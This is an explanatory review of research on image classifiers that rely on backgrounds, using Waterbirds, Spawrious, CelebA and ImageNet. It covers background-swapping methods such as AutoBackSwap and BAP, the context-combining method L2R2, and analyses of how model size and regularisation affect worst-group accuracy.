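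Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7, the first image shows a waterbird on a lake, and the second shows a landbird in a forest. In the blend, the waterbird and the lake both have 70% of their original brightness, and the label is 70% "waterbird". The strength of the lake therefore predicts the label as well as the strength of the bird does.

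CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. If a rectangle cut from a waterbird photo contains only lake and covers a quarter of the new picture, it still adds 25% "waterbird" to the label. Scenery usually covers more of a picture than the bird, so the area of water may predict these labels better than the visible part of the bird does.

Roder and Schweighofer tested such augmentation on Waterbirds. All their methods used flips and random crops, and one version of ERM added mixup, CutMix and colour changes. With all four groups in the training data, these additions barely changed worst-group accuracy, from 74.9% to 74.3%. When the training data excluded the minority groups, the additions lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%.

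They suspect that heavy augmentation made the network rely more on backgrounds, but they did not test this. Accuracy on the tuning images was similar with and without the augmentation, so the network had not simply failed to learn. The three additions were always used together, so it is unclear which one caused the drop. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet-50, the drop was only from 21.4% to 19.4%, within the variation between runs.

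### How AutoBackSwap makes new training images

Swapping backgrounds requires a mask, which marks the object's pixels, and drawing one for every training image is slow. Roder and Schweighofer compare their method with a 2021 method by Chang and others that needs masks for the whole training set. Chang and others' method trains the network on the original images and two altered versions of them. One version keeps the object and replaces its surroundings, and the network should still give the original label. The other removes the object and fills the hole, and a penalty discourages the network from giving the original label.

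Their method, AutoBackSwap, needs masks for only a few hundred images:

1. Someone marks the object roughly in a small sample. For Waterbirds, one person took just over four hours to mark 287 images, each divided into a grid of 16 by 16 patches.
2. A small network, the detector, learns from this sample to predict which patches belong to the object.
3. The detector processes the whole training set and produces two masks per image. The mask for cutting out the object is strict, so that little of the old scenery comes with it. The mask for clearing the background is generous, so that no piece of the object remains.
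4. An image-completion network called AOT-GAN fills the hole in each background.
5. At each training step, the program picks an object and rotates, resizes and shifts it. It then picks a class at random and pastes the object onto a background from that class.
6. The classifier trains by ERM on these composites, with each object's own label.

Choosing a class at random in step 5 substitutes for choosing a type of background, so nobody has to label the backgrounds. Once trained, the classifier takes ordinary whole images and doesn't need the detector.

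The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The classifiers started from pretrained networks, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | All four groups | No minority groups | No minority groups, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% | 21.4% |
| ERM with heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 20.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 20.4% |
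| Chang and others | 85.7% | 79.1% | 45.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 89.8% |

Only the two methods that use masks did well without minority groups on the ResNet-50. AutoBackSwap's 92.2% is close to the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached when bird and background were uncorrelated in training, so AutoBackSwap seems to remove most of the harm from the correlation.

Kirichenko and colleagues reported 89.9% for DFR on a network trained without minority groups, but they used minority images to retrain the last layer. DFR reached only 15.1% here because it had no minority images for that step either.

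Two features of this test favour AutoBackSwap. The test images are composites much like those the method makes. The researchers also tuned every method on the version with minority groups and kept the same settings when they removed those groups, which someone whose data lacked these groups couldn't do. The other methods had the same tuning advantage, however, and still did poorly.

### Results on generated images

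The dogs in Spawrious have no pasted edges, which makes it a somewhat harder test for a method that trains on composites. Roder and Schweighofer trained the detector on 400 images for each task. They got the patch labels from SAM 3, a general program for outlining objects, to imitate marking by hand. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Task | ERM | Group DRO | Chang and others | AutoBackSwap |
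|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.7% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.4% |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7% | 47.3% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% |

(The names of the many-to-many levels follow the dataset's code, which disagrees with the paper that introduced it.)

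AutoBackSwap made no difference on the easy one-to-one task, where ERM was already accurate. On the medium one-to-one task, worst-group accuracies differed widely even though the shared background partly breaks the correlation. In the many-to-many tasks, the two methods that use masks clearly beat the rest. AutoBackSwap did not reliably beat the method of Chang and others on the medium and hard versions, but its masks were much less detailed.

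A worst-group accuracy of 64.3% also means that the network misclassifies more than a third of the images in that group. Swapping backgrounds removes a misleading clue, but the network still has to learn the differences between breeds from the dogs that remain in the training set.

The researchers built another test, Spurious Vehicles, from generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks, with the same structure as the many-to-many tasks. On the worst group, ERM got 9.5% accuracy and DFR got 9.2%, both far below the 25% expected from guessing. AutoBackSwap got 87.2%, almost the same as the 87.5% for the method of Chang and others, and 90.1% when complete masks replaced its detector.

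In further tests of AutoBackSwap on Waterbirds, coarse grids of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 patches substantially lowered worst-group accuracy, however many images had labels. Grids finer than 16 by 16 helped a little if there were enough labelled images.

The method for filling holes mattered less. AOT-GAN beat the better simple methods by only about 2 points in worst-group accuracy, and filling a hole with the average colour of the remaining background worked nearly as well. Filling holes with plain grey or random noise worked worst.

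How the backgrounds were chosen hardly mattered either. Without minority groups in training, worst-group accuracy was 92.2% whether the program balanced the actual background types or used the bird's class as a substitute, and 91.7% when it drew backgrounds at random. This fits the formula above, in which backgrounds need not be equally common as long as the choice doesn't depend on the label.

### Removing the background from a network's features

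AutoBackSwap trains a classifier for one task, whereas Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, use composites to alter a pretrained network's features, which several classifiers can then share. They work with CLIP and SigLIP 2, vision-language models trained to match images with their captions. These models turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.

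Their method starts from the observation that the embedding of a scene is close to the sum of the embeddings of its parts. Let $v_a$ be the embedding of an object alone, $v_b$ that of a background alone, and $v_{a,b}$ that of the object pasted onto the background. They measure

$$S=\frac{v_{a,b}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{a,b}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}$$

which equals 1 when the scene's embedding points in exactly the same direction as the sum. Across 300,000 composites, $S$ averaged 0.90–0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.79–0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.63–0.75 for networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

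These scores are suggestive but need some caution, because embeddings from vision-language models lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated images have fairly similar embeddings. That alone would raise $S$, and the comparison between models doesn't show how much of the difference is due to this effect.

If embeddings add up in this way, averaging can isolate the object's part. Zaazou and Thomas call their method background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP):

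1. Paste one object onto $K$ random backgrounds, and use the original network to calculate an embedding for each composite.
2. Average the embeddings and rescale the result to length 1. This is the object's anchor, the target for training.
3. Paste the object onto new random backgrounds and adjust the network so that every composite's embedding points in the same direction as the anchor.
4. Freeze the network and fit a linear classifier on its features for the task in hand.

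Before rescaling, the anchor is approximately

$$v_{\text{object}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_{\text{background},k}$$

As $K$ grows, the average on the right approaches a constant that is the same for every object, so it can't help tell classes apart. The random variation around that constant shrinks in proportion to $1/K$.

To check whether the anchors added anything, the researchers trained a control network on the same composites with ordinary labels. They fitted a new linear classifier in each case, using Waterbirds images in which either 95% or 100% of the backgrounds matched the bird. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

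| Network | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Control with labels | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

Exposure to the composites accounts for much of the improvement, but BAP added 20 points for CLIP when the correlation was perfect. The control's features probably still contained information about the background, which the linear classifier could use. In another task, with men mostly on construction sites and women mostly in kitchens, the SigLIP 2 control matched BAP at 95% correlation but scored 12 points lower at 100%.

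The 100% figure applies only to the images used for the linear classifier. BAP had already trained on about 5,000 birds from the collection that supplied the birds in Waterbirds, pasted onto scenes that included oceans and rainforests. This set excluded the birds in the Waterbirds tuning and test sets, but the network had still seen many waterbirds against land before the test, although without the two class labels.

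Near-additivity also explains less of the result than the method's derivation suggests. An anchor made from a single background contains that background's whole embedding, yet worst-group accuracy with such anchors was still 87.1%, compared with 92.1% for anchors made from 16 backgrounds. Replacing the anchors with one random target for waterbirds and another for landbirds gave 90.2%. Forcing many composites of an object towards one point is apparently enough to suppress the background.

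The anchors matter more for other tasks. With random targets, worst-group accuracy fell to 11.7% and 7.1% on two pairs of bird species from CounterAnimal, a dataset of natural photographs. Averaged anchors preserve distinctions between individual birds, which are lost with two random targets because these keep only the waterbird–landbird distinction.

With its normal anchors, BAP did help on natural photographs. On CounterAnimal, where SigLIP 2 had to tell bramblings from bulbuls, BAP raised its worst-group accuracy from 36.3% to 56.7% without training on that task. On NICO++, the researchers fitted classifiers on cars that always appeared on grass and trucks that always appeared on water. BAP raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy there by 30 points, even though its composites had included other vehicles but no trucks.

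The altered network largely lost the ability to recognise scenes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 81% to 1% on oceans and from 93% to 0% on classrooms. It fell less for scenes dominated by one structure, such as igloos (93% to 81%) and windmills (97% to 70%). The change was also easy to undo. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers later fine-tuned the whole network on ordinary Waterbirds images, so they recommend keeping its features fixed.

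### Bad masks and pasted edges

A mask that is too large brings some of the old background along with the object. A mask that is too small cuts off parts such as beaks and tails. Zaazou and Thomas tested both errors with CLIP on the fully correlated version of Waterbirds:

| Mask | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accurate outline | 91.6% |
| Enlarged by 15 pixels | 89.9% |
| Shrunk by 21 pixels | 90.5% |
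| Rectangle around the bird | 82.5% |

A rectangle around a bird includes a lot of scenery, so pasting it onto a new background also pastes in part of the old habitat. Swapping backgrounds this way was still much better than not swapping them.

Roder and Schweighofer got a different result for small masks. AutoBackSwap's accuracy fell considerably when they trained the detector to mark only patches completely filled by the bird, but training it to mark any patch with even one pixel of bird did little harm. The results may differ because Zaazou and Thomas took their backgrounds from a separate collection of scenes, whereas AutoBackSwap reuses the training images. If its mask misses a wing, the wing stays in the background, and the program later pastes other birds over or beside it.

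Automatic masks can also fail when a photograph contains several objects or a very thin one, such as a spider. Some methods avoid a separate detector by using the areas that most influenced an existing classifier's answer to make the mask. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) point out in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* that if the classifier relies strongly on the background, those areas may be in the background, so the mask would preserve the clue it was meant to remove.

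A network could also learn to rely on pasted edges, which mark the object's position in every composite but are absent from ordinary photographs. Zaazou and Thomas blur the edges slightly to reduce this risk, and BAP's gains on natural photographs suggest that it doesn't depend on them. There is less evidence for AutoBackSwap, because all three of its test sets contain composites or generated pictures. It also places objects without regard to perspective or plausibility, which didn't prevent good results on those tests but might matter elsewhere.

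Background swapping does not remove misleading clues inside the mask. In the X-rays of collapsed lungs, a mask around the chest would probably include the drain that reveals the diagnosis. Swapping can remove objects outside the mask, such as the traffic lights behind the cars in UrbanCars, without anyone having to identify them as clues.

### When the background is useful evidence

Random backgrounds teach a classifier to ignore scenery even when the object is hard to see. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 95% of each kind appear on the usual background. If the appearance of the bird and the background are independent for each kind, an ideal classifier multiplies their odds:

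$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid \text{bird},\text{background})}{P(\text{landbird}\mid \text{bird},\text{background})}=\text{odds from bird}\times\text{odds from background}$$

A blurred bird that is 60% likely to be a waterbird, judging by its appearance, has odds of 1.5. Water behind it multiplies those odds by 19, giving 28.5, or a probability of 97%. A clear bird that is 99.9% certain to be a waterbird has odds of 999. Land behind it divides those odds by 19, which still leaves a probability of 98%.

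An ideal classifier would therefore rely on the background for the blurred bird and hardly at all for the clear one. A classifier that ignored backgrounds would be wrong on about 40% of similarly blurred birds, instead of 5%. These figures apply only while the background is 95% reliable. Where scenery and species are unrelated, a classifier that followed the background would be wrong half the time, and the blurred bird would be the better clue.

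Janouskova and colleagues argue that research on spurious correlations too often treats every link between object and background as a mistake. In one of their examples, CLIP classified a tightly cropped car as a plug but recognised it in the whole photograph. In another, it recognised a cropped apple but classified it as a tennis ball when the surroundings were included.

Their method, Localize to Recognize Robustly (L2R2), keeps both sources of evidence:

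1. A general object detector finds the object from a text prompt such as "dog" or "mushroom".
2. One classifier examines the cropped object and another examines the whole image.
3. A simple rule combines their answers. If the detector finds nothing, the method uses the whole-image answer.

The researchers compared several rules for the third step. One uses a learned weight for each classifier on each class. Another, labelled "object first" in the table, uses the object classifier's answer if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and otherwise uses the answer with the higher confidence. The table's first two rows use Hard ImageNet, which has 15 ImageNet classes with strong links between object and background.

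| Test images | Whole image | Object | Learned weights | Object first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ImageNet | 97.3% | 97.8% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Hard ImageNet, unusual backgrounds | 81.3% | 85.9% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Dog breeds | 90.3% | 91.3% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| Spawrious | 43.2% | 91.3% | 77.0% | 91.3% |
| Fungi | 43.2% | 43.1% | 48.3% | 44.7% |

Cropping alone more than doubled accuracy on Spawrious and did no noticeable harm on the other sets. Learned weights did best on four of the five sets, including the unusual backgrounds, but scored 14 points lower on Spawrious than using the object alone. The tuning images for Spawrious had the same misleading backgrounds as the training images, and the whole-image classifier was 99.9% accurate on them, so they could not show that it would fail later. The object-first rule avoided this loss but gained less on the other sets.

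The Hard ImageNet figures are optimistic because the researchers prompted the detector, though not the classifiers, with the name of the correct class, which would be unknown in ordinary use. The figures show what L2R2 could achieve if locating the right object were easy.

Two classifiers often do better than one even when they examine the same thing. To test for this, the researchers also combined pairs of whole-image classifiers and pairs of object classifiers, choosing the rule for each pair on tuning images:

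| Pair of classifiers | Hard ImageNet, unusual backgrounds | Fungi |
|---|---|---|
| Two whole-image | 82.9% | 48.5% |
| Two object | 86.6% | 47.2% |
| Object and whole-image | 88.8% | 48.3% |

The mixed pair did best on unusual backgrounds, so the object and the whole image seem to contribute different information. On fungi, two whole-image classifiers did just as well as the mixed pair, so the gain on fungi in the previous table is not evidence that keeping context separate helps.

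An experiment using the dataset's written records of where each specimen grew gives clearer evidence for fungi. Janouskova and colleagues counted how often each species occurred in each habitat and used these frequencies to adjust the classifiers' probabilities. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to 48.2% for the object classifier and from 43.5% to 47.3% for the whole-image classifier. The calculation assumes that the picture gives no separate clue to the habitat, which is more plausible when the image is cropped to the mushroom. Knowing the month or the material on which the fungus grew also helped, but less.

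The paper's most striking claim is that combining crops and whole images raised the accuracy of BioCLIP, a biological version of CLIP, from 18.6% to 37.8% on fungi. This is harder to accept, because the rule for combining them chose whichever of two answers had the higher confidence, so it could be right only when at least one of them was right. The separate accuracies were 18.6% and 16.9%, so the combined accuracy could be at most 35.5%. Some other difference, perhaps in how the researchers averaged over species, must account for part of the increase.

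L2R2 needs a detector and up to twice as much classification for each image, while background swapping adds work only during training. But L2R2's users can decide, after training the classifiers, how much the background should count. With the object-first rule, they do this by choosing the threshold $t$. A low value suits a wildlife camera in an unfamiliar region, and a high one suits a mushroom identifier used in the same forests where people took the training photographs. As Spawrious showed, users can't find the right value for unusual backgrounds by tuning on images with the usual ones.

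## Model size when the training set is fixed

Training a larger network on the same images usually raises average accuracy, but it isn't obvious whether this helps with unusual backgrounds. A larger network may learn more about birds, but it also has more capacity to rely on the background and memorise the exceptions. Two studies of Waterbirds seem to have opposite results.

### Two experiments on Waterbirds

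In their study of overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and kept it fixed. It turned each photograph into a list of features $x$. They multiplied this list by a random matrix $W$ and set negative values to zero, which gave $m$ new features:

$$\text{ReLU}(Wx)\in\mathbb{R}^m$$

They then trained a linear classifier on the new features, reweighting the loss so that all four groups counted equally. The matrix stayed random throughout, so the model's size depended only on $m$, which they varied from 1 to 10,000.

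A model with only 90 random features had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%. It could not fit the training set and misclassified 17.7% of its worst training group. Models large enough to fit every training label had a worst-group error of at least 42.4% on new images, although their average error was lower. These large models made the most errors on waterbirds on land, although they had labelled all 56 such training images correctly. They had apparently memorised those images without learning anything that applied to new ones.

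The pattern was stronger on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the smallest group was blond men. The models were small ResNets that differed in width, the number of units in each layer. The narrowest had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while those wide enough to fit every training label had worst-group errors above 60%.

Pham and colleagues studied model size under ERM, the usual choice when the backgrounds are unlabelled. They trained whole networks from several families, including ResNet, VGG and MobileNet, and varied either the width or the depth (the number of layers). They started some networks from pretrained parameters and others from random ones, and trained each until it fitted nearly all the training labels.

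Making the networks larger did not clearly increase worst-group error in any of these series. Larger pretrained networks did steadily better on Waterbirds, where ResNet-152's worst-group error was "approximately 18.39%" lower than ResNet-18's. That figure could mean percentage points or a proportion of the original error. An error of 60% would fall to about 42% in the first case and about 49% in the second. Size made little difference to pretrained networks on two CelebA tasks, or to networks trained from scratch on any of the image datasets.

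### Why memorising exceptions can favour the background

A large model can label every Waterbirds training image correctly by relying on the background and memorising the 240 images, out of 4,795, where the background is misleading. It can also rely on the bird and memorise the images its bird features get wrong. If those features are right 90% of the time, that would be about 480 images, twice as many. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the solution that memorises fewer images. By this count, a large model would rely on the background unless its bird features were right on more than 95% of the images.

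They analyse this idea in a toy model, a linear classifier with three kinds of input. One number carries the core feature and varies around +1 or −1 depending on the label. Another carries the spurious feature and varies around +1 or −1 depending on the background. The remaining $N$ numbers are random noise. When $N$ is large, each training image's noise pattern barely overlaps with any other's. The classifier can therefore use that pattern to correct its prediction for one image without affecting the rest, which is how the toy model represents memorisation.

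Many classifiers then fit all the training labels. Gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the one that solves

$$\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every image } i$$

up to a scaling factor that does not affect its answers. Every memorised image needs some weight on its noise pattern and so adds to the total being minimised.

In a simplified case, the background number is exactly +1 or −1, and the core number is the label plus normally distributed noise of variance 1, so its sign matches the label 84% of the time. Let $v$ be the squared length of each image's noise pattern, and assume that the patterns don't overlap. Raising one image's score by $\Delta$ then adds $\Delta^2/v$ to the sum of the squared weights.

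A classifier with a weight of 1 on the background gives the majority images the required score of 1. It gives the minority images −1, so each of them needs another 2 and costs $4/v$. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the core feature falls short on half of all the images, at an average cost of $1/(2v)$ per training image. With $n$ training images, of which $n_{\min}$ are in minority groups, the totals are

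$$\text{background: } 1+\frac{4\,n_{\min}}{v},\qquad \text{core: } 1+\frac{n}{2v}$$

The background classifier is cheaper when fewer than an eighth of the images are in minority groups. In Waterbirds, they make up a twentieth.

The smallest-norm classifier may mix the two features, so comparing classifiers that use only one doesn't settle what training will produce. Sagawa and colleagues prove a result that allows for mixtures. If at most about one image in 2,000 is in a minority group, the background is clear enough and there are enough noise features, the smallest-norm classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. With similar data but no noise features, a classifier trained with reweighting can get less than a quarter of that group wrong. The theorem shows that increasing model size can do serious harm, but it requires a far more extreme imbalance than the one in Waterbirds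 and doesn't predict the amount of harm on a real dataset.

The toy model also explains why reweighting stops working. A classifier that fits every label meets the same constraints whatever weight each image has, so the group weights do not appear in the minimisation above. Given enough training, ERM and reweighting therefore lead to the same classifier.

### When larger models help the worst group

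In their simulation with 3,000 examples, described earlier, the researchers varied two properties of the data. One was the majority share. At 90%, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. At 50%, large models did better than all the small ones.

The other property was the spurious-to-core information ratio,

$$r=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{spurious}}}$$

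where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in that feature. A high ratio means that the spurious feature is a clearer sign of the background than the core feature is of the label. Small models had the advantage only when the ratio was about 1 or more. Raising it made large models worse but had little effect on small ones. When the researchers removed the information from the spurious feature, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

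For photographs, this suggests that increasing model size would do the most harm when the birds are blurred or half hidden but the lake behind them is easy to recognise. Features that identify birds more reliably should reduce the harm, because a model that classifies by the bird would then have fewer images to memorise.

Subsampling changes the balance from the other side. After it cuts Waterbirds to 56 images per group, the background is wrong for 112 of the remaining 224 images. Bird features that are right 90% of the time leave only about 22 to memorise. As this count would suggest, larger models did better on the worst group of all three datasets when Sagawa and colleagues subsampled the training data. These are their results for CelebA:

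| Training | Share of training images used | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, small model | 100% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Subsampling, large model | 3.4% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

A strong penalty on large weights also helped large models trained with reweighting, by stopping them from fitting every label. With this penalty, larger models did better on Waterbirds over the range of sizes tested, but a small model was still best on CelebA and in the simulation.

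The researchers point out that the spurious feature in their simulation is attractive because it is less noisy. In photographs, a network might rely on the background because it is simpler, even if the bird is a perfectly reliable clue. Their account of memorisation doesn't cover that case.

### Why the two studies are compatible

The table compares the Waterbirds results by training objective and by the part of the model that grew. The first four rows are from Sagawa and colleagues and the last three from Pham and colleagues.

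| Objective | What grew | Worst-group error as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Random features | Rose from 26.6% to at least 42.4% |
| ERM | Random features | Stayed high, around 44% |
| Subsampling | Random features | Fell |
| Reweighting with a strong penalty | Random features | Fell over the range tested |
| ERM | Random features | Fell, then levelled off at about 50% |
| ERM | Depth or width, pretrained | Fell |
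| ERM | Depth or width, from scratch | Hardly changed |

Both teams tested ERM on random features and got poor results from large models. Under ERM, a small model can lower its training loss by relying on the background. Reweighting removes that advantage, but only for models that can't fit every label. The harm from size that Sagawa and colleagues found therefore arises mostly because large models lose the benefit of reweighting, which ERM never provides.

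Adding random features and switching to a larger pretrained network also have different effects. Random features give a classifier more capacity to fit labels, but all are computed from the output of the same frozen ResNet-18, so they contain no new information about the bird. A pretrained ResNet-152 has its own features, learned from ImageNet, which includes many birds. Its advantage over ResNet-18 may come more from the quality of those features than from the number of parameters.

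The networks that Pham and colleagues trained from scratch fit this explanation, since larger ones did no better. The experiments on last-layer retraining also suggested that 4,795 images are too few to teach a network good bird features without pretraining.

Model size matters less on Waterbirds than the training procedure. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for their ERM baseline, less than half of what Idrissi and colleagues got from well-tuned ERM. Pham and colleagues used the same settings for every network in a series, which makes the comparison simple, but those settings may have suited some sizes better than others.

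The advice to keep a model small also applies only to the kind of model Sagawa and colleagues enlarged. In their earlier work on group DRO, a reweighted ResNet-50 had a worst-group error of 12.0%, less than half that of the best model with random features, despite being far larger. Neither study varied the size of a pretrained network while training all of it with reweighting, so they don't show whether a larger one would help when group labels are available. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained networks when group labels are unavailable, and group DRO otherwise.

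### Regularisation and reliance on the background

Under ERM, very large models may still rely on the background in a way that a simple linear model would not. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses this for models that predict a number by minimising squared error. Each input has a core part $x$, such as an object, and a spurious part $b$, such as its background. The two parts are correlated, but the label $y$ depends only on $x$ and random noise.

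To measure reliance on the background, they replace the object with an unrelated one and leave the background alone:

$$C=\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(f(\tilde{x},b),\,y\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $\tilde{x}$ is the core part of an unrelated image and $y$ is the original label. If the output for a truck on blue water still tends to follow the label "boat", then $C$ is positive.

For ordinary linear regression with more training examples than inputs, they show that $C$ is zero on average, however strong the correlation. The core part already contains everything the background could reveal about the label, so using the background as well does not improve predictions on average. This no longer holds with ridge regularisation, which penalises the squared weights.

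An example with one core number and one background number shows why. Suppose the label equals the core number, both numbers have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. With unlimited data and a penalty of strength $\tau$, the best weights are:

| Penalty $\tau$ | Weight on core | Weight on background | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
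| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The penalty is smaller for two moderate weights on clues that usually agree than for one large weight, so it moves some of the weight to the background. With a very strong penalty, $C$ falls again because all outputs shrink towards zero.

Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where $C$ is positive and still rising. Tuning a model on images with the usual backgrounds therefore favours some reliance on them. They find that models rely more on the background when it varies mainly along a few directions, their measure of simplicity. In an experiment with photographs of boats and trucks, spreading the backgrounds' variation more evenly across directions reduced $C$.

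Their result on model size concerns random features again. They show that a model with far more random features than training examples gives almost the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde{\lambda}=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda$$

where $2d$ is the number of inputs, $n$ the number of training examples, $p$ the number of random features and $\lambda$ the penalty used in training. The values $\mu_1$ and $\tilde{\mu}$ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the function that the model applies to each random feature. The first term is positive even if $\lambda$ is zero, so a very large model relies on the background as though someone had added a penalty. In one of their experiments, with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, a common choice of function gave a hidden penalty of about 0.05.

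The first term doesn't contain $p$ and the second shrinks as $p$ grows, so adding features to a model already much larger than its training set should not increase its reliance on the background. The levelling-off in the Waterbirds experiments is similar. Adding training examples reduces the first term, which would reduce reliance on the background in this setting while the penalty is small.

The formula also helps explain why strong regularisation helped in some experiments and hurt in others. A strong penalty helped large models trained with reweighting because it prevented memorisation. In the earlier work on group DRO, however, a strong penalty made ERM much worse on the worst group. Under ERM, following the background lowers the average loss, so a penalty can encourage the model to share weight between the object and the background.

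It is uncertain how far the theory applies to image classifiers. The proof about model size requires an untrained first layer and doesn't cover pretraining. The exact formula for reliance on the spurious part in linear regression assumes normally distributed inputs and a label that is a linear function of the core part. A two-layer network that the researchers trained on coloured digits and on boats and trucks still relied on the spurious part with almost no penalty, which agrees with the theory. But $C$ is a covariance, so it doesn't directly give the error on waterbirds on land. The theory also assumes that the object contains all the information the model needs, whereas Sagawa and colleagues assumed a noisy core feature, to which the background could add information.

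### Larger and more accurate ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet has no small set of known exceptions like the 240 in Waterbirds, so researchers have compared classifiers by altering the test images. On ImageNet-9, more accurate networks tended to have smaller BG-gaps, but the results that Xiao and colleagues give for five ImageNet-trained networks show how loose that trend is:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Background only | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
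|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 67.9% | 15.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.2% | 11.9% | 67.8% | 11.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 17.8% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 20.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 points |
| Most accurate network | 80.0% | 20.6% | 77.6% | 7.8 points |

EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but the gap is twice as large for EfficientNet-B0, which is a much smaller network. Size might explain the difference, but the two networks also have different designs, and either the design or the training recipe might explain it instead.

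Wide ResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 with wider layers, so it allows a cleaner comparison. The wider network had a larger BG-gap than ResNet-50 when both were trained on ImageNet (8.7 points compared with 6.0), but a smaller one when both were trained on the nine broad classes of IN-9L (12.6 points compared with 14.3). Differences of a few points between single networks may come from details of training, so it is unclear from these figures whether width alone helps or harms.

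Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, compared 32 existing networks on 31,801 ImageNet photographs. They left out photographs in which the object filled less than 5% or more than 70% of the picture. In one test they covered the object with white, and in another they kept it and replaced its surroundings with white or a texture. They describe their networks as differing in "expressive power", but they order them by accuracy on unaltered photographs. These are their results for seven networks with the object covered:

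| Network | Unaltered | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 0.89% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.5% | 0.93% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7% | 1.55% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.7% | 2.28% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 83.6% | 3.78% |
| ResNeXt-50, extra training data | 84.6% | 3.75% |
| ResNeXt-101, extra training data | 87.4% | 5.88% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct for 0.1% of images. The most accurate network identified many more objects from their surroundings than ResNet-18, although it still failed on 94% of the images. When the researchers replaced the surroundings instead, all the networks lost accuracy, but the more accurate ones lost less. This matches the finding on ImageNet-9.

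The order in the table doesn't follow the number of parameters. EfficientNet-B1 has less than a fifth as many parameters as ResNet-101 but did more than twice as well with the object covered. The study therefore mainly compares more accurate networks with less accurate ones. The two networks at the bottom of the table were also trained on up to a billion extra images, so their results can't isolate the effect of size on a fixed training set.

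The test with covered objects has another weakness. Sehwag and colleagues note that ImageNet's annotations sometimes miss part of the object, or mark only some of the ants in a picture, which leaves the rest uncovered. They hoped to allow for this by comparing each network with ResNet-18. But a better network is probably also better at recognising what was left uncovered, which may explain part of the rise from 0.89% to 5.88%.

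### Noise on the object and noise on the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues tried to separate how much a network uses the background from how well it copes with damaged images in general. They collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, sorted into ten classes such as bird, ship and truck. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained a new last layer to recognise these classes. All the networks then scored above 90% on unaltered test images, so they differed little in ordinary accuracy.

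The researchers added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths. If $a_{\text{object}}$ and $a_{\text{background}}$ are the accuracies with noise in each place, and $\bar a$ is their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{background}}-a_{\text{object}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

A network that scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object has an RFS of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The maximum is 1, and a negative value means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise in the object. The denominator adjusts for how little the two accuracies can differ when a network is almost always right or almost always wrong.

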